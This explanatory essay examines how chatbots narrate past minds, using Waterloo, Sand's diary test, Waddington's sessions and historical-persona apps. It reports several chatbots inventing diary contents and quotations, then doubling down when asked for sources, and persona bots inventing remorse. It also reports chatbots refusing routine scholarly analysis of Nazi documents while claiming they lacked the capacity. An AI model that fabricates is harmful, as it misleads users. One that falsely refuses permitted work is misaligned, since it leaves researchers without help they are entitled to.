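# When language models narrate past minds and future events that no one can check, and how they should show the limits of what they know

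## What could count as knowing a past mind or a future event

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people ask them all kinds of questions, including what a dead person felt and what will happen years from now. Historians and forecasters have worked on such questions for much longer, and have ways of showing readers where the evidence stops. A chatbot can use the same confident tone whether its answer appears in many books or in none.

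Fabrication, which the technical literature mostly calls hallucination, is presenting invented content as fact. A reader can catch a fabricated date or book title by looking it up, but there is often nothing to look up for an inner state, which is what a person felt, thought, wanted or intended at some moment. If a chatbot writes that Napoleon woke on the day of Waterloo thinking of his son, nobody can show that the sentence is false. It is still a fabrication if the chatbot had no basis for it, even if it happens to be true.

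### How a language model arrives at an answer

Developers make a model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model processes a very large collection of text and predicts each next word from the words before it. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to make the words that actually came next more probable. The model learns a great deal of factual knowledge this way, along with grammar and a command of many styles. But the target is always the next word, whether a historian took the sentence from an archive or a novelist made it up. Only differences in the surrounding words can distinguish the two during pretraining.

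In post-training, developers train the model further on instructions, ratings of its answers and rewards. This training turns it from a text predictor into an assistant that answers questions or sometimes declines to answer them.

When a user types something, the model computes a probability for every possible next word, and the program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Given the words "On the morning of Waterloo, Napoleon felt", a model will put some probability on "confident", some on "uneasy" and some on "ill". It can always produce a continuation, whether or not anybody ever knew how Napoleon felt. Post-training can make "no one recorded it" a more likely continuation, but it often fails to. The training data also holds little or nothing from after a certain date, called the knowledge cutoff. Many chatbots can now search the web, which helps with recent events but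 not with a letter that exists only on paper.

### Five situations, one battle

On 18 June 1815 Napoleon's army fought the Duke of Wellington's near Waterloo, in what is now Belgium, and lost after Prussian troops joined the battle. A question about Napoleon that day can fall into any of five situations.

1. *Learned record*: a record exists and the model has learned it. What did Napoleon tell his generals at breakfast about his chances?
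2. *Unread record*: a record exists, but the model's training text did not include it. What did he write that spring in a letter that only a recent scholarly edition prints?
3. *No record*: there was a fact of the matter, and no record of it survives. What went through his mind when a general warned him about the English infantry?
4. *Pending event*: the thing has not happened, and a known date will settle it. For someone at that breakfast: will the French win today?
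5. *No possible test*: nothing could settle it at any date. Would he have won if Marshal Grouchy had kept the Prussians away?

The historian Andrew Roberts writes that Napoleon told his senior generals over breakfast that the French had "ninety chances in our favour, and not ten against us". Writers have repeated the line so often that a large model has very probably learned it.

In the modern edition of Napoleon's correspondence, his letters to his brother Joseph from April and May 1815 are numbered 39,393 and 39,687 (Lentz 2018). In WTJ's *Napoleon's Correspondence*, an online translation that uses an older numbering, the order for the attack at Waterloo is number 22,060. If both series run by date, as they appear to, the newer one has about seventeen thousand items that the older one lacks. It is hard to say how many of those any given model has learned, because developers seldom publish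 full lists of their training texts.

General Reille warned Napoleon that English infantry in a good position was impregnable from the front. Roberts reports that those present remembered Napoleon giving a dismissive shrug and no reply. There is no record of what he was thinking when he shrugged.

A question can move between situations. By nightfall the pending event had become a recorded one, and a letter found in an attic would turn a question with no record into one whose record no model has read. The question about Grouchy cannot move, however many letters turn up, because it concerns a battle that never took place. Napoleon himself had no doubts about it. On St Helena, the island of his exile, he blamed Grouchy's "imbecility" and told his doctor that he would otherwise have won, according to Selin, in *What did Napoleon say about the Battle of Waterloo?*

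An unverifiable claim is one that no available evidence can confirm or refute, now or within any stated time. Flat answers about the thought behind the shrug and about Grouchy are both unverifiable claims. A resolvable forecast is a prediction with a date and a test that will show whether it came true. Napoleon made a clear one as he rose from the table, when he said that if the army carried out his orders well, "tonight we shall sleep in Brussels".

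### A letter about a feeling is evidence of the feeling

Not every inner state belongs under "no record", because people talk and write about what they feel. But suppose a letter turned up in Napoleon's handwriting, dated at dawn on 18 June, with the words "I am afraid". It would be excellent evidence of fear, but we would still have to infer the feeling from the letter, and we could be wrong. He might have written it to hurry a reinforcement, or in a mood that had lifted by breakfast.

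A commander talking to his generals before a battle has every reason to sound sure, so Napoleon's "ninety chances" prove little alone. Roberts also considers what Napoleon did. He had his robes of state brought along for an address to the Belgians, and he ordered a well-done shoulder of mutton for that evening. On that basis Roberts writes that Napoleon "certainly seems" to have believed he would win. At the same meal Napoleon also called Wellington a bad general, but Roberts doesn't believe he meant it, arguing that each man rated the other highly by then. Roberts thus accepts one of Napoleon's statements about his own opinions and rejects the other because of evidence from elsewhere.

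Napoleon's later testimony, which Selin collects with references, makes it even harder to know what he felt before Waterloo. In December 1815 he told the Count de Las Cases, a companion in exile, that none of his battles had presented less doubt to his mind. In November 1816 he told the same man that during the events of 1815 he had "felt the presentiment of an unfortunate result". The two remarks can just about be reconciled, since the later one concerns the whole year and a man may be sure of a battle and gloomy about his reign. Or perhaps, after eighteen months of defeat, he had come to prefer a different account; Selin notes that fate became his official explanation. Both remarks also come to us through Las Cases's book. A chatbot could quote Napoleon in support of either "Napoleon felt certain of victory" or "foreboding haunted Napoleon", so it should tell the reader who reported what,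 and when.

### How historians handle the gaps

Thucydides, who wrote the history of the war between Athens and Sparta in the fifth century BC, faced this problem acutely because his book is full of speeches. He explains his method in chapter 22 of Book 1. He had heard some of the speeches himself and got others from informants, and nobody could remember them word for word. So he gave his speakers the words he thought each occasion called for, while keeping as close as he could to the general sense of what was really said. He set a stricter standard for events and tested the reports, including his own impressions. He is honest about this method, but he states it only once. When the politician Cleon argues at length in Book 3 for putting the men of Mytilene to death, the text doesn't show which parts a listener remembered and which parts Thucydides supplied because he thought the occasion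 demanded them.

The philosopher and archaeologist R. G. Collingwood gave the most developed modern account of what a historian may fill in. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robin George Collingwood* (2006), he gave his lecture on the historical imagination in 1935, and it was later included in *The Idea of History*, which appeared after his death. In that book he takes the case of Julius Caesar, whom the sources place in Rome on one day and in Gaul on a later one. The sources don't describe the journey, but the historian supplies it "with a perfectly good conscience" because the evidence requires it. The evidence doesn't require the names of the people Caesar met on the road or what he said to them, so a writer who adds these is doing a novelist's work.

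Victor Hugo did this with Napoleon's breakfast remark. In the Standard Ebooks text of his novel, Napoleon "cheerfully" exclaims to Marshal Ney, before breakfast arrives, that they have ninety chances out of a hundred. Napoleon may have been cheerful, but Hugo included the detail because the scene needed a mood.

Collingwood thought that novelists and historians both have to build a coherent picture. The historian's picture must also be true, and we can judge that only by its relation to evidence. When a language model writes fluently about a past mind, the text is nearly always coherent, and readers easily assume that coherence is enough.

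Collingwood argues that historians can know past thoughts by re-enacting them. A historian reading an emperor's edict works out what situation the emperor was dealing with, what alternatives he had and why he might choose this one, and so thinks the emperor's thought again. Feelings cannot be recovered this way. Collingwood writes that we shall never know how the flowers smelt in the garden of Epicurus, and we cannot relive the triumph of Archimedes, but we can recover what these men thought because we have the evidence for it.

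The order that Napoleon gave at eleven that morning suits the method well. In WTJ's translation, he sets the attack for about 1 p.m., with the village of Mont-Saint-Jean, where the roads meet, as the target, and assigns twenty-four guns to fire on the troops there. A historian can follow that reasoning and even find fault with it, but the document doesn't record what it was like to dictate the order.

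Collingwood also made the stronger claim that the historian revives the very same act of thought, not merely one like it. Robson (2024), in *Acts of Thought and Re-enactment in Collingwood's Philosophy of History*, reports that other philosophers have largely ignored this claim, and that those who discuss it almost universally reject it. The argument here doesn't depend on it. A more pressing worry is that Collingwood separates thought from feeling too sharply. Napoleon's confidence was both a judgement about the odds and a mood, and only the judgement leaves much trace in orders. Collingwood also thought that politicians writing their memoirs remember the emotions of a crisis very well but misremember the policies they favoured, so even one's own past thoughts need proof such as a letter. The talk on St Helena suggests that remembered emotions are no more reliable.

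In practice, historians deal with this by marking inferences, wording each sentence so that readers can see what it is based on. Roberts does this throughout the breakfast scene, writing that Napoleon "seemed" confident, reporting his shrug "according to those present", and adding that Napoleon was wrong when he claimed that the enemy outnumbered him. The historian Natalie Zemon Davis went further in her book on Martin Guerre, a sixteenth-century French peasant. According to the London Review of Books, Guerre disappeared, and eight years later a man arrived claiming to be him. Guerre's wife accepted the man, but what she privately believed is a question about her inner state. Finlay (2015) writes that Davis wanted room for the "perhapses" and "may-have-beens" that a film of the story had left out, and quotes her warning that the book was "in part my invention", though closely controlled by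 the voices of the past.

In *AI Is Trained to Avoid These 3 Words That Are Essential to Learning*, Wineburg and Ziv (2025) describe how historians open a document: they glance at the contents, then go straight to the bottom to see who wrote it, when, and how the writer was connected to the events. A chatbot's answer often lacks this information. In their pilot study, students evaluated a ChatGPT answer that cited no sources, and one praised it because "it touches on everything you could think of to ask". The three words in the title are "I don't know", which Wineburg and Ziv argue models are trained to avoid. The American Historical Association has published a similar complaint, that language models answer "with the confidence of an oracle".

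Wineburg and Ziv's article is an opinion piece and gives no figures for the pilot. They also say that when a user asks a chatbot to weigh the evidence for and against a claim, the answer often includes qualifications and expert disagreement. So the assured tone is at least partly a default that a different question can change.

### Saying how sure one is

A hedge is wording that weakens a claim, such as "probably" or "her letters suggest". Some hedges are much more useful than others. "His orders for the evening suggest that Napoleon expected to win" points to evidence the reader can check. "Napoleon perhaps felt a quiet dread" offers no evidence, and the dread may be made up despite the "perhaps". Abstention means declining to give a definite answer, by saying that it is not known or that the question cannot be settled. Abstention is the right answer for the thought behind the shrug, and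 it can still be informative if it also reports the shrug.

When the answers to questions will eventually be known, a speaker can state their confidence in each claim as a number, and others can check those numbers against the outcomes. A speaker is well calibrated if their claims prove right about as often as their stated confidence implies, so about nine in ten of the claims they call 90% likely turn out true. A single case cannot show whether a speaker is well calibrated. Napoleon lost at Waterloo, but someone who gave him a 90% chance of winning could still be well calibrated, because about one in ten such forecasts should fail.

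The Brier score measures forecasts case by case. It is (stated probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and lower is better. Take Napoleon's ninety chances as a probability of 0.9 for a French victory, and compare a general who would have called it even:

- Napoleon: (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81
- The doubtful general: (0.5 − 0)² = 0.25

The error is squared so that forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of an event is *p* but considers announcing *q*. The expected score is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which simplifies to (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). This is smallest, and therefore best, when *q* equals *p*.

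Calibration alone is not enough, though. Roberts credits Napoleon with sixty victories in seventy battles. Someone who gave him a 6/7 chance of winning before each battle would have been perfectly calibrated without knowing which ten he would lose. Their average Brier score would have been about 0.12, while a forecaster who could pick out the ten losses would have scored a perfect 0.

This arithmetic needs a known outcome. It works for a pending event once the day has come, and for any recorded fact, since one can ask a model for a probability and then check the record. The thought behind the shrug has no known outcome, so there is no 0 or 1 to put into the formula. A speaker can still call one reading of the evidence more likely than another, but nobody will ever score that claim, so the reader has to judge it by the evidence the speaker gives.

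### Asserting and speaking in character

To assert something is to present it as true and be answerable for it. When an actor playing Napoleon declares that he fears no one, he asserts nothing about Napoleon, and nobody in the theatre thinks he is lying. Chatbots can both make assertions and play characters. A persona is a character that a model is instructed to speak as, and several companies sell conversations with personas of historical figures.

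A theatre audience knows from the stage and the ticket what kind of speech to expect, but a user in a chat window may have only a name and a portrait to go by. The model produces a persona's lines by the same next-word prediction it uses for a plain answer. Users also don't treat everything a persona says as make-believe, since people go to a talking Napoleon partly to learn about Napoleon. A pupil who asks it which island Napoleon came from and whether he was afraid at Waterloo gets both answers in the same voice, but can look up only the first.

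## The wartime diary of Setsuko S.: three chatbots asked about a text they had not read

In *AI Is an Anti-Primary Source Machine*, the historian Jordan Sand (2026) describes asking three chatbots about a diary they had not read. Students in Sand's course on modern Japan at Georgetown University read one paragraph from the diary of a 16-year-old girl, whom Sand calls Setsuko S. Her family printed the diary privately, in Japanese, in 2019. Sand made the English translation, and the text is not online. In spring 2026, a puzzling misquotation in a student's paper made Sand wonder whether a language model had acquired the translation. Sand asked Google's Gemini Pro, the standard version of ChatGPT and the Chinese model DeepSeek what Setsuko S. said about Saipan in her diary.

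Saipan is a Pacific island that Japan ruled from 1914 until American forces took it in the summer of 1944. Setsuko was in the countryside in Shizuoka, on the Japanese mainland, going to school and working in an airplane factory. Her entry is dated 20 August, more than a month after the battle ended, and begins with that day's newspaper, which had picked up an American report on the last hours of the Japanese on the island. She writes that her compatriots had shaken the world, "showing they were fine Japanese, not to be shamed". She ends with the vow "Let me become a Japanese woman no weaker than" the women who gave their lives there.

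The story had passed through several people before it reached her. Setsuko credits the *New York Times*, but Sand traces it to Robert Sherrod, a correspondent for *Time* magazine. In *The Nature of the Enemy*, Sherrod reported that civilians were jumping from a cliff or wading into the sea, including three women who combed their long hair on the rocks and then walked into the water hand in hand. He also reported that the Americans had interned 10,000 of the island's 20,000 civilians. Japanese newspapers exaggerated the deaths. According to the Saipan Tribune's *Was report of Japanese suicides in WWII on Saipan really true?*, the historian Haruko Taya Cook holds that most of the civilians survived, and that the Japanese government announced that everybody was dead although it knew many had surrendered. Setsuko's vow was thus a response to a partly false story, which is much of the paragraph's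 value to Sand, whose students use it to ask how people on the home front knew what they knew.

### What the chatbots answered

Gemini Pro replied that Setsuko was a typist for a company on Saipan, and added several paragraphs that claimed to summarize her diary.

| | The diary, in Sand's translation | Gemini Pro's account |
|---|---|---|
| The writer | A schoolgirl and factory worker in Shizuoka | A typist on Saipan |
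| How she knew of the battle | From a newspaper, weeks later | By "watching the horizon fill with American ships" |
| First words | The entry opens with "Today's newspaper" | The diary opens with "Now begins our cave life" |
| Where the feeling ends | A vow to match the women who died | "Profound disillusionment", after "pride and duty" |

ChatGPT gave several lines of direct quotation, all of them false. Gemini Pro praised the diary as "one of the most powerful civilian testimonies", and ChatGPT called it "one of the most frequently cited". ChatGPT's claim is very unlikely to be true, because one family printed the book for itself.

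DeepSeek answered, correctly, that there were no "widely known public records or verifiable historical sources" about such a diary. This answer was limited to public records and left open whether Setsuko had kept a diary. The diary did exist, so an answer denying it would have been wrong, even though it would have sounded just as modest.

Sand then asked Gemini Pro and ChatGPT further questions and, as a careful reader would, asked for their sources. Both elaborated on what they had already invented. This is unsurprising, because a chatbot produces each reply by continuing the whole conversation so far, and once the typist has been mentioned, the most likely next sentences are about the typist.

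*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), a much larger experiment, found the same drift. It tested a range of models with questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, and a second model played the user and asked two follow-up questions each time. The models had to cite sources for their factual claims, and an automated judge looked up the sources and read them. In the three subjects where the judge checked citations, fabrication rates rose as the conversation went on, and between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in first answers turned up again later. In programming the rate fell, apparently because the follow-up questions narrowed to one function or one bug.

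Fan and colleagues also distinguish inventing a source from inventing the contents of a real one, and found the second far more common. On the questions about research papers, GPT-5.2 in its reasoning mode got the reference wrong for 28% of claims and credited the source with content it did not support for 74%. With web search on, the figures were 6% and 52%. Setsuko's diary is a case of invented contents, since the diary is real and a chatbot could have named it correctly while making up every line. Web search would have helped Sand's chatbots little, because the text was not online.

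### Why anyone could catch this one

Someone can show that a model invented a person's feeling only if they have a record of the real one that the model has not learned. Such records are rare. A chatbot that quotes Napoleon on Waterloo may be recalling his words, and there is no record of what he was thinking when he shrugged. Setsuko's diary was a written record that hardly anyone outside her family and Sand's classroom had read, and the person questioning the chatbots was one of the few who had.

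In the diary, Setsuko already knows of the defeat and asks for the strength of the dead. Gemini Pro's account gives her almost the opposite feeling, with her faith fading as defeat approaches. Almost anyone who didn't know the diary would have found this believable, because a civilian trapped on Saipan might well have gone from pride to despair as the American ships arrived.

Gemini Pro's claim about what the diary showed is false whatever Setsuko privately felt, though her vow may not have expressed her feelings. This was a school diary, which pupils wrote as homework and as a form of self-discipline, and Sand remarks that Setsuko's last line must have pleased a patriotic teacher. Two years later she was working as a nanny for an American family in Tokyo, who became close enough to her to help pay for college. Perhaps she had doubts in 1944 that she kept out of her homework.

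The change of place did as much damage as the change of feeling. Gemini Pro presented Setsuko as an eyewitness instead of a newspaper reader, which removed the evidence of how propaganda reached a schoolgirl. A student who relied on the answer would have had no reason to ask where Setsuko got her information.

### The commonest story and the individual one

Sand's explanation is that chatbots rely on the most popular sources and leave out minority voices, which the article calls the "lowest common denominator problem." Sand points out that the question consisted of little more than a Japanese woman's name, a diary and Saipan. It didn't mention the battle or place the diarist on the island. She could have been a honeymooner after the war, or a resident during the quieter years of Japanese rule. But most English-language writing that connects Saipan with Japan is about the battle, so the chatbots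 put her in it.

The borrowed opening line is the best evidence for this. Gemini Pro attributed "Now begins our cave life" to a typist who never existed, but a quick search led Sand to its source, the diary of an unidentified Japanese soldier, possibly on Saipan. Popular online accounts of the battle often quote the line.

*The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) also supports this with an experiment. Models were trained on artificial statements that shared most of their wording but had different correct answers, with one kind up to a hundred times as frequent as the other. The greater the imbalance, the more often a model gave the common answer to the rare question. Models also made this error more often when the words that distinguished the rare question made up a smaller share of it. In Sand's question, only Setsuko's name pointed to her in particular. The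 match isn't exact, because the models in the experiment had at least been trained on the rare answer.

Other details fit less well. The best-known story about the civilians of Saipan is the mass suicide, and Setsuko's real entry is all about it. If Gemini Pro had repeated that story, the invented diary would have been closer to the real one. A gradual loss of faith sounds more like what a present-day reader hopes to find in a war diary. Sand allows for this by saying that chatbots generate the answer "most likely to be desired", but that is a different cause from popularity. Pretraining favours what is frequent in the training text, and post-training on people's ratings favours what people like. Nobody can tell the two effects apart from a single answer by a finished chatbot.

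DeepSeek's refusal to answer is harder to explain this way, because the model must have learned about the battle from much the same popular accounts. The popularity of a story can explain what a chatbot invents, but whether it invents anything probably depends more on how developers train and score their models.

### How much weight three chats can bear

Sand rightly hesitates to draw a general conclusion from the test, which covered one diarist and one opening question, with no repeated runs and no control over the chatbots' settings. A chatbot picks each word partly at random, so in another run Gemini Pro might have declined and DeepSeek might have invented a nurse.

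Results in *HalluHard* suggest that DeepSeek's good answer did not reflect general caution. Fan and colleagues found that, without web search, DeepSeek's V3.2 model had an average fabrication rate of about 76% across the four subjects, compared with 62% for Gemini 3 Pro and 59% for GPT-5.2. These were models of early 2026, and the questions were chosen to be hard, but DeepSeek did worse than the models from the two companies whose chatbots made things up when Sand asked about the diary.

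A separate set of 350 short questions in the same work helps explain why chatbots are prone to guess about a real but obscure diary. Models more often declined to answer about artworks and papers that the researchers had invented, and more often guessed about real ones that few people had heard of. The researchers hypothesize that an obscure item leaves some traces in the training text, enough to prompt a guess. That text may contain nothing about Setsuko herself, but it contains plenty about Saipan and wartime diaries. Tests that use only invented names could therefore make chatbots look more cautious than they would be when asked about her.

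Sand took the inventions as a sign that the chatbots did not have the translation. That is likely but not certain, because a model can be trained on a text and still be unable to reproduce it. In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) blanked out fictional or obscure names in passages from 16 little-known old books and asked four models to supply them. The models got none right in 240 attempts. We can't tell from that result alone whether they had never seen the books or had retained too little of them, though the difference doesn't matter to the person asking.

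*Chronologic* is also the closest large-scale equivalent of Sand's test. Its 866 questions draw on 187 English-language texts from 1831 to 1930, including diaries and letters, and the researchers avoided authors who are often quoted online. In one question, the model must say how central the British politician Thomas Babington Macaulay was to Western education in India, answering as the Indian nationalist historian Baman Das Basu would have in 1922. Basu gave the credit to Indians, who had founded the Hindu College long before Macaulay wrote on the subject. One of the wrong answers comes from a colonial government report of 1882, which credits Macaulay. A model that repeats the official account will fail this question much as Gemini Pro failed with Setsuko.

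None of the models Underwood and colleagues tested represented the past in a fully persuasive way. But reasoning models could usually identify their own poor answers as weak when those answers appeared as options in a multiple-choice question. So a model may be able to recognize a bad imitation and still produce it when asked to write freely. The benchmark's aim differs from Sand's because it rewards an answer that some writer of the given kind could plausibly have written, and a plausible diary entry by a Japanese schoolgirl would still not be the one Setsuko wrote.

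### Goebbels' diary in three sessions

In *The Presence of Absence*, Lorna Waddington (2026), a historian at the University of Leeds, describes asking ChatGPT about *Der Giftpilz*, an antisemitic children's book of 1938. ChatGPT named the publisher, Julius Streicher, as the author instead of Ernst Hiemer, and corrected itself when Waddington objected. In the same session, it directed her to a mention of the book in the diary of Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister, and she looked up the entry and found that it was real.

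In a later session ChatGPT denied that the diary mentioned the book at all, so someone who had asked only then would have had no reason to look for the reference. In a third session it recommended a supposedly scholarly source, but the link opened a neo-Nazi edition with a preface honouring the publisher as a martyr. Waddington writes that ChatGPT gave all of these answers, including the true diary reference, "with identical confidence". She caught the errors because she already knew the material, and she says that the failures are visible only to "the people who least need the tool".

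Waddington has found these tools useful, as they have led her to Japanese foreign ministry records she had not known existed. She distinguishes four kinds of failure in sessions with seven chatbots.

*Structural absence* means that an answer leaves out something well documented. In June 2025 she asked four models about effective forest management, and all four left out Indigenous practices. They supplied the material when she pointed this out, but none explained the omission until she challenged them a second time. Her diagnosis is close to Sand's. She compares training data to an archive that people have filled, mostly in the West and in English, with what they thought worth recording and could digitize.

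*Governed suppression* is a refusal presented as an inability. One chatbot told her it lacked the capacity to analyse the Hossbach Memorandum, a record of a Nazi planning meeting that undergraduates have studied for decades. Another time, a chatbot began reading an uploaded record of Hitler's conference with his commanders in November 1939, identified its title and date, and then claimed it could not process the document. DeepSeek's answer to Sand seems to have been an honest report of its limits, but a chatbot's "I can't" is not always one. Writing in Times Higher Education, Waddington and de Blacquiere-Clarkson have asked developers to publish their filtering criteria and let verified researchers override them.

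*Representational distortion* occurs when a model gets wrong the material it has been given. A chatbot describing an antisemitic German election poster mistook caricatures of Jewish politicians for idealized "Aryans". The poster's whole argument depended on those caricatures.

The changing answers about Goebbels' diary fit best under *epistemic instability*, where what a chatbot presents as knowledge is unreliable. In Waddington's example, Gemini attributed a passage from Hitler's *Mein Kampf* to the British military writer Liddell Hart, dated it to 1932 and supplied a plausible historical context.

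Waddington gives examples but no counts, so we cannot tell from her sessions how common these failures are. She also argues that they "are not bugs awaiting a patch", and the evidence on this is mixed. A newer model left out Indigenous forestry again in March 2026, but the average fabrication rate in *HalluHard* fell from 72% for GPT-5 to 59% for GPT-5.2, so at least some kinds of fabrication become rarer as models improve.

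Asking the chatbot to explain its own behavior doesn't clarify much either. ChatGPT once refused Waddington's request to draw a German soldier of 1940 but agreed to draw one of 1941, the year Germany invaded the Soviet Union. When she asked why, it answered that 1940 was more closely associated with Nazi ideology.

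## Chatbots that speak as historical figures: Himmler, Anne Frank and Hedy Lamarr

The chatbots that Sand and Waddington questioned replied as assistants and talked about the dead in the third person. Other products give the model a persona, so that the dead person answers as "I". This takes little work to set up. The developer writes a system prompt, which the model receives before the user's first message, with instructions on whom to speak as and how. People who talk about themselves mention what they thought and wanted, so a chatbot that imitates them will keep producing claims about inner states, whether or not it has learned anything to base them on.

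### Himmler's regret

In January 2023 Sidhant Chadda, a software engineer in San Jose, released an app called Historical Figures Chat. It used OpenAI's GPT-3 to imitate more than 20,000 people, including Heinrich Himmler, who led the SS and directed the murder of Europe's Jews. Asked about his legacy, the Himmler chatbot replied, "Unfortunately, my actions went much further than I intended", then expressed regret for the "terrible acts" under his command. Bunk's *AI Chatbot Mimics Anyone in History*, an excerpt from a Washington Post report, quotes the answer.

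The reply contains one claim about what Himmler had intended and another about what he felt later. The first contradicts his October 1943 speech to SS generals at Posen, in which he talked openly about exterminating the Jews and called it a glorious page in German history. According to the Post, some of the app's figures expressed regret that the real people never expressed. Nobody can rule out that Himmler felt some private remorse in the weeks before he killed himself in British custody in May 1945, but there is no evidence of it, and the app presented him as having said it aloud.

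The Forward's *Artificial intelligence chat app lets you talk to virtual high-ranking Nazis* (2023) describes a test by Zane Cooper, a doctoral student at the University of Pennsylvania with a master's degree in history. Cooper expected the app's Henry Ford to do well on routine topics such as the assembly line but to fail on Ford's antisemitism. When he asked about it, the simulated Ford replied that he did not hate Jewish people and that his articles against them "were wrong and offensive". In another answer, which the Post quotes, the simulated Ford attributed his reputation to "a few isolated incidents".

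The real Ford is a more complicated case than Himmler. He published anti-Jewish articles for years, and in 1927 he published an apology for them as part of settling a libel suit. Louis Marshall, the president of the American Jewish Committee, wrote the apology. In 1938 Ford accepted a medal from Nazi Germany. A historian could report that Ford apologized, but would add who wrote the apology and why, so that readers could judge whether he meant it. The app's Ford said he was sorry without giving that context. Cooper's complaint that the app attributed remorse to people who had never displayed any is accurate for Himmler but slightly overstated for Ford.

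Cooper told the Post it was as if all the ghosts had hired "the same PR consultants". The most likely cause is post-training. Developers train their models to avoid hateful statements, and this training seems to have carried over into the parts that the model played. When a Reddit user pointed out that GPT-3 flags controversial content, Chadda acknowledged that this was a limitation. Sand attributed the invented typist on Saipan to the popularity of a story in the training text. That explanation works less well here, because few books describe a repentant Himmler. But a model will have processed many apologies by other disgraced officials, and they tend to sound like this one.

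Chadda did warn users. Popular Science's *‘Historical’ AI chatbots aren’t just inaccurate—they are dangerous* quotes a note on the app's home page saying that it "uses limited data to best guess what conversations may have looked like". Each conversation also began with a warning that it might not be accurate. Chadda conceded to Rolling Stone that ChatGPT's confidence and inaccuracy were a "dangerous combination" for users who might think its statements had sources. But Apple's App Store listed the app under education, as suitable for anyone over nine, with a description that promised the feeling of "really talking to these historical figures". The warning also applied equally to every line, so a child who asked the Ford chatbot about the assembly line and then about Jews had no way to tell that the first answer was probably sound and the second was not.

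GPT-3 is several generations old, and current models make far fewer factual mistakes. A newer model might not have improved the Himmler chatbot, though, because the facts about him were already easy to find.

### Anne Frank, before and after

SchoolAI, a company in Utah, lets teachers set up chatbots for their classes. In January 2025 its collection of historical figures included Anne Frank. Wilkins reports in *Schools Using AI Emulation of Anne Frank* that Henrik Schönemann, a historian in Berlin, tried the chatbot and found that it avoided blaming the Nazis for her death. It suggested remembering the importance of learning from the past "instead of focusing on blame", and asked how history could help to build a more tolerant world. Schönemann wrote that the chatbot "violates every premise of Holocaust-education".

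The company responded within days. SchoolAI's *Strengthening ethical AI in classrooms* (2025) explains that the system prompts strictly instructed the chatbots to keep answers short, stay in character and keep to the theme of a lesson. The company found nothing in the prompts that directly played down historical events, but a question such as "Who killed you?" had been getting partial answers. In the example it published, the Anne Frank chatbot had said before the change that she died of illness in a concentration camp, and had suggested focusing on a better future. After the change, it gave a fuller account of her death in the first person, added a third-person note in square brackets, and then returned to her voice.

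| What the new answer contains | What supports it |
|---|---|
| She died at Bergen-Belsen in early 1945, after more than two years in hiding | Well documented |
| In the note: the Nazi regime orchestrated the Holocaust, in which millions died | Well documented |
| "Despite the tragedy", she believed in the goodness of people | A diary entry from before her arrest |
| People should remember history to create a peaceful future | No source; it reads like the moral of a school lesson |

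The note steps out of the role to supply the omission that people had complained about, but it does not correct the invented belief. Anne Frank did write that "in spite of everything" she still believed people were really good at heart, but that was in July 1944, about three weeks before the police found the hiding place. In the same entry, she wrote of an approaching thunder that would one day destroy them too. SchoolAI's answer puts the belief directly after her death in the camp, so a pupil will naturally understand that she kept her faith in people to the end.

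The diary cannot show that, because it stops before the arrest. Hannah Goslar, a school friend who talked to Anne through a fence at Bergen-Belsen, later remembered her crying and saying that she had no parents any more. One person's memory of a few minutes doesn't settle what Anne thought of humanity in the last weeks of her life, but it concerns the right place and time, and it is some evidence against the cheerful sentence in the revised answer.

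SchoolAI could have had the chatbot say that nobody knows what Anne Frank believed by then. But the real Anne Frank knew what she felt, so a character who answers "I don't know what I felt" is no longer convincing. An assistant that speaks about her in the third person avoids this problem. The more faithfully a model stays in character, the harder it becomes to show where the record ends. SchoolAI's new prompts partly address this by requiring important context "independent of staying in character", but the published example applies that rule to the facts about the Holocaust and not to her beliefs.

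### Hedy Lamarr and consent

A chatbot of Hedy Lamarr was made with more care than companies offering thousands of figures can give to each one. Lamarr, who came from a Jewish family in Vienna, was a Hollywood star and helped to invent frequency hopping, an early contribution to wireless communication. In the summer of 2024, a doctoral researcher who had worked in German museums built the chatbot in English and German, partly to see whether AI could make overlooked people more visible. It ran for 25 days at an exhibition in Bergen, Norway. Its conversations with visitors were set in a Hollywood café in 1951, five minutes before a press conference.

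The builder wrote 64 instructions covering Lamarr's life, her inventions, some of her real remarks, and limits on tone and topic. They told the chatbot to give short replies, avoid modern language and mention nothing after 1951. For everything else, it relied on what its model, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, had learned in training, as the builder gave it no letters, patents or interviews to search. Even the instructions drew partly on a doubtful source. Along with interviews and documentaries, the builder used Lamarr's autobiography, which was ghostwritten and which she disowned.

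The model followed only some of its instructions. In a test in April 2025, it listed *Ecstasy* among the films that made Lamarr famous in the 1940s, although its instructions dated her role to 1933. It was also instructed to mention that her parents had opposed her first marriage, to the arms manufacturer Friedrich Mandl, because he had connections to Mussolini and Hitler, but in the test it referred only to "a difficult marriage". The chatbot avoided Nazism, antisemitism and her Jewish ancestry unless a visitor asked very precisely. When asked about her heritage, it described it as "one of culture and resilience".

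The same reply ended with a remark that people's brains are far more interesting than their looks, which is very close to something the real Lamarr said. A visitor would have heard her own opinion, a wrong date and a euphemism within a few sentences, with nothing to tell them apart.

The builder also asked the chatbot what Lamarr thought of people simulating her voice without her consent. It replied that this was "a violation of personal rights and integrity". The builder, who had not cloned her voice but had animated her likeness without permission, saw the irony. The reply is nearly worthless as information about Lamarr, because any persona could have given it. It happens to agree with the evidence, since Lamarr sued the software company Corel in the 1990s, when she was over eighty, for using her portrait on its packaging without permission. An assistant could have cited the lawsuit, but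 the persona could not because its instructions kept it in 1951.

GPT-4o mini was a small model even in 2024, and a current one would follow 64 instructions much better. But there would still be no way to get Lamarr's consent. *Digital Dybbuks and Virtual Golems*, a paper on simulated witnesses of the Holocaust, includes consent and transparency among its five tests for such duplicates. A living survivor can consent and help decide what the duplicate may say. A notice on the screen might make the Lamarr chatbot transparent, but it could not replace her consent, which she never gave.

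### Products that ask for feelings

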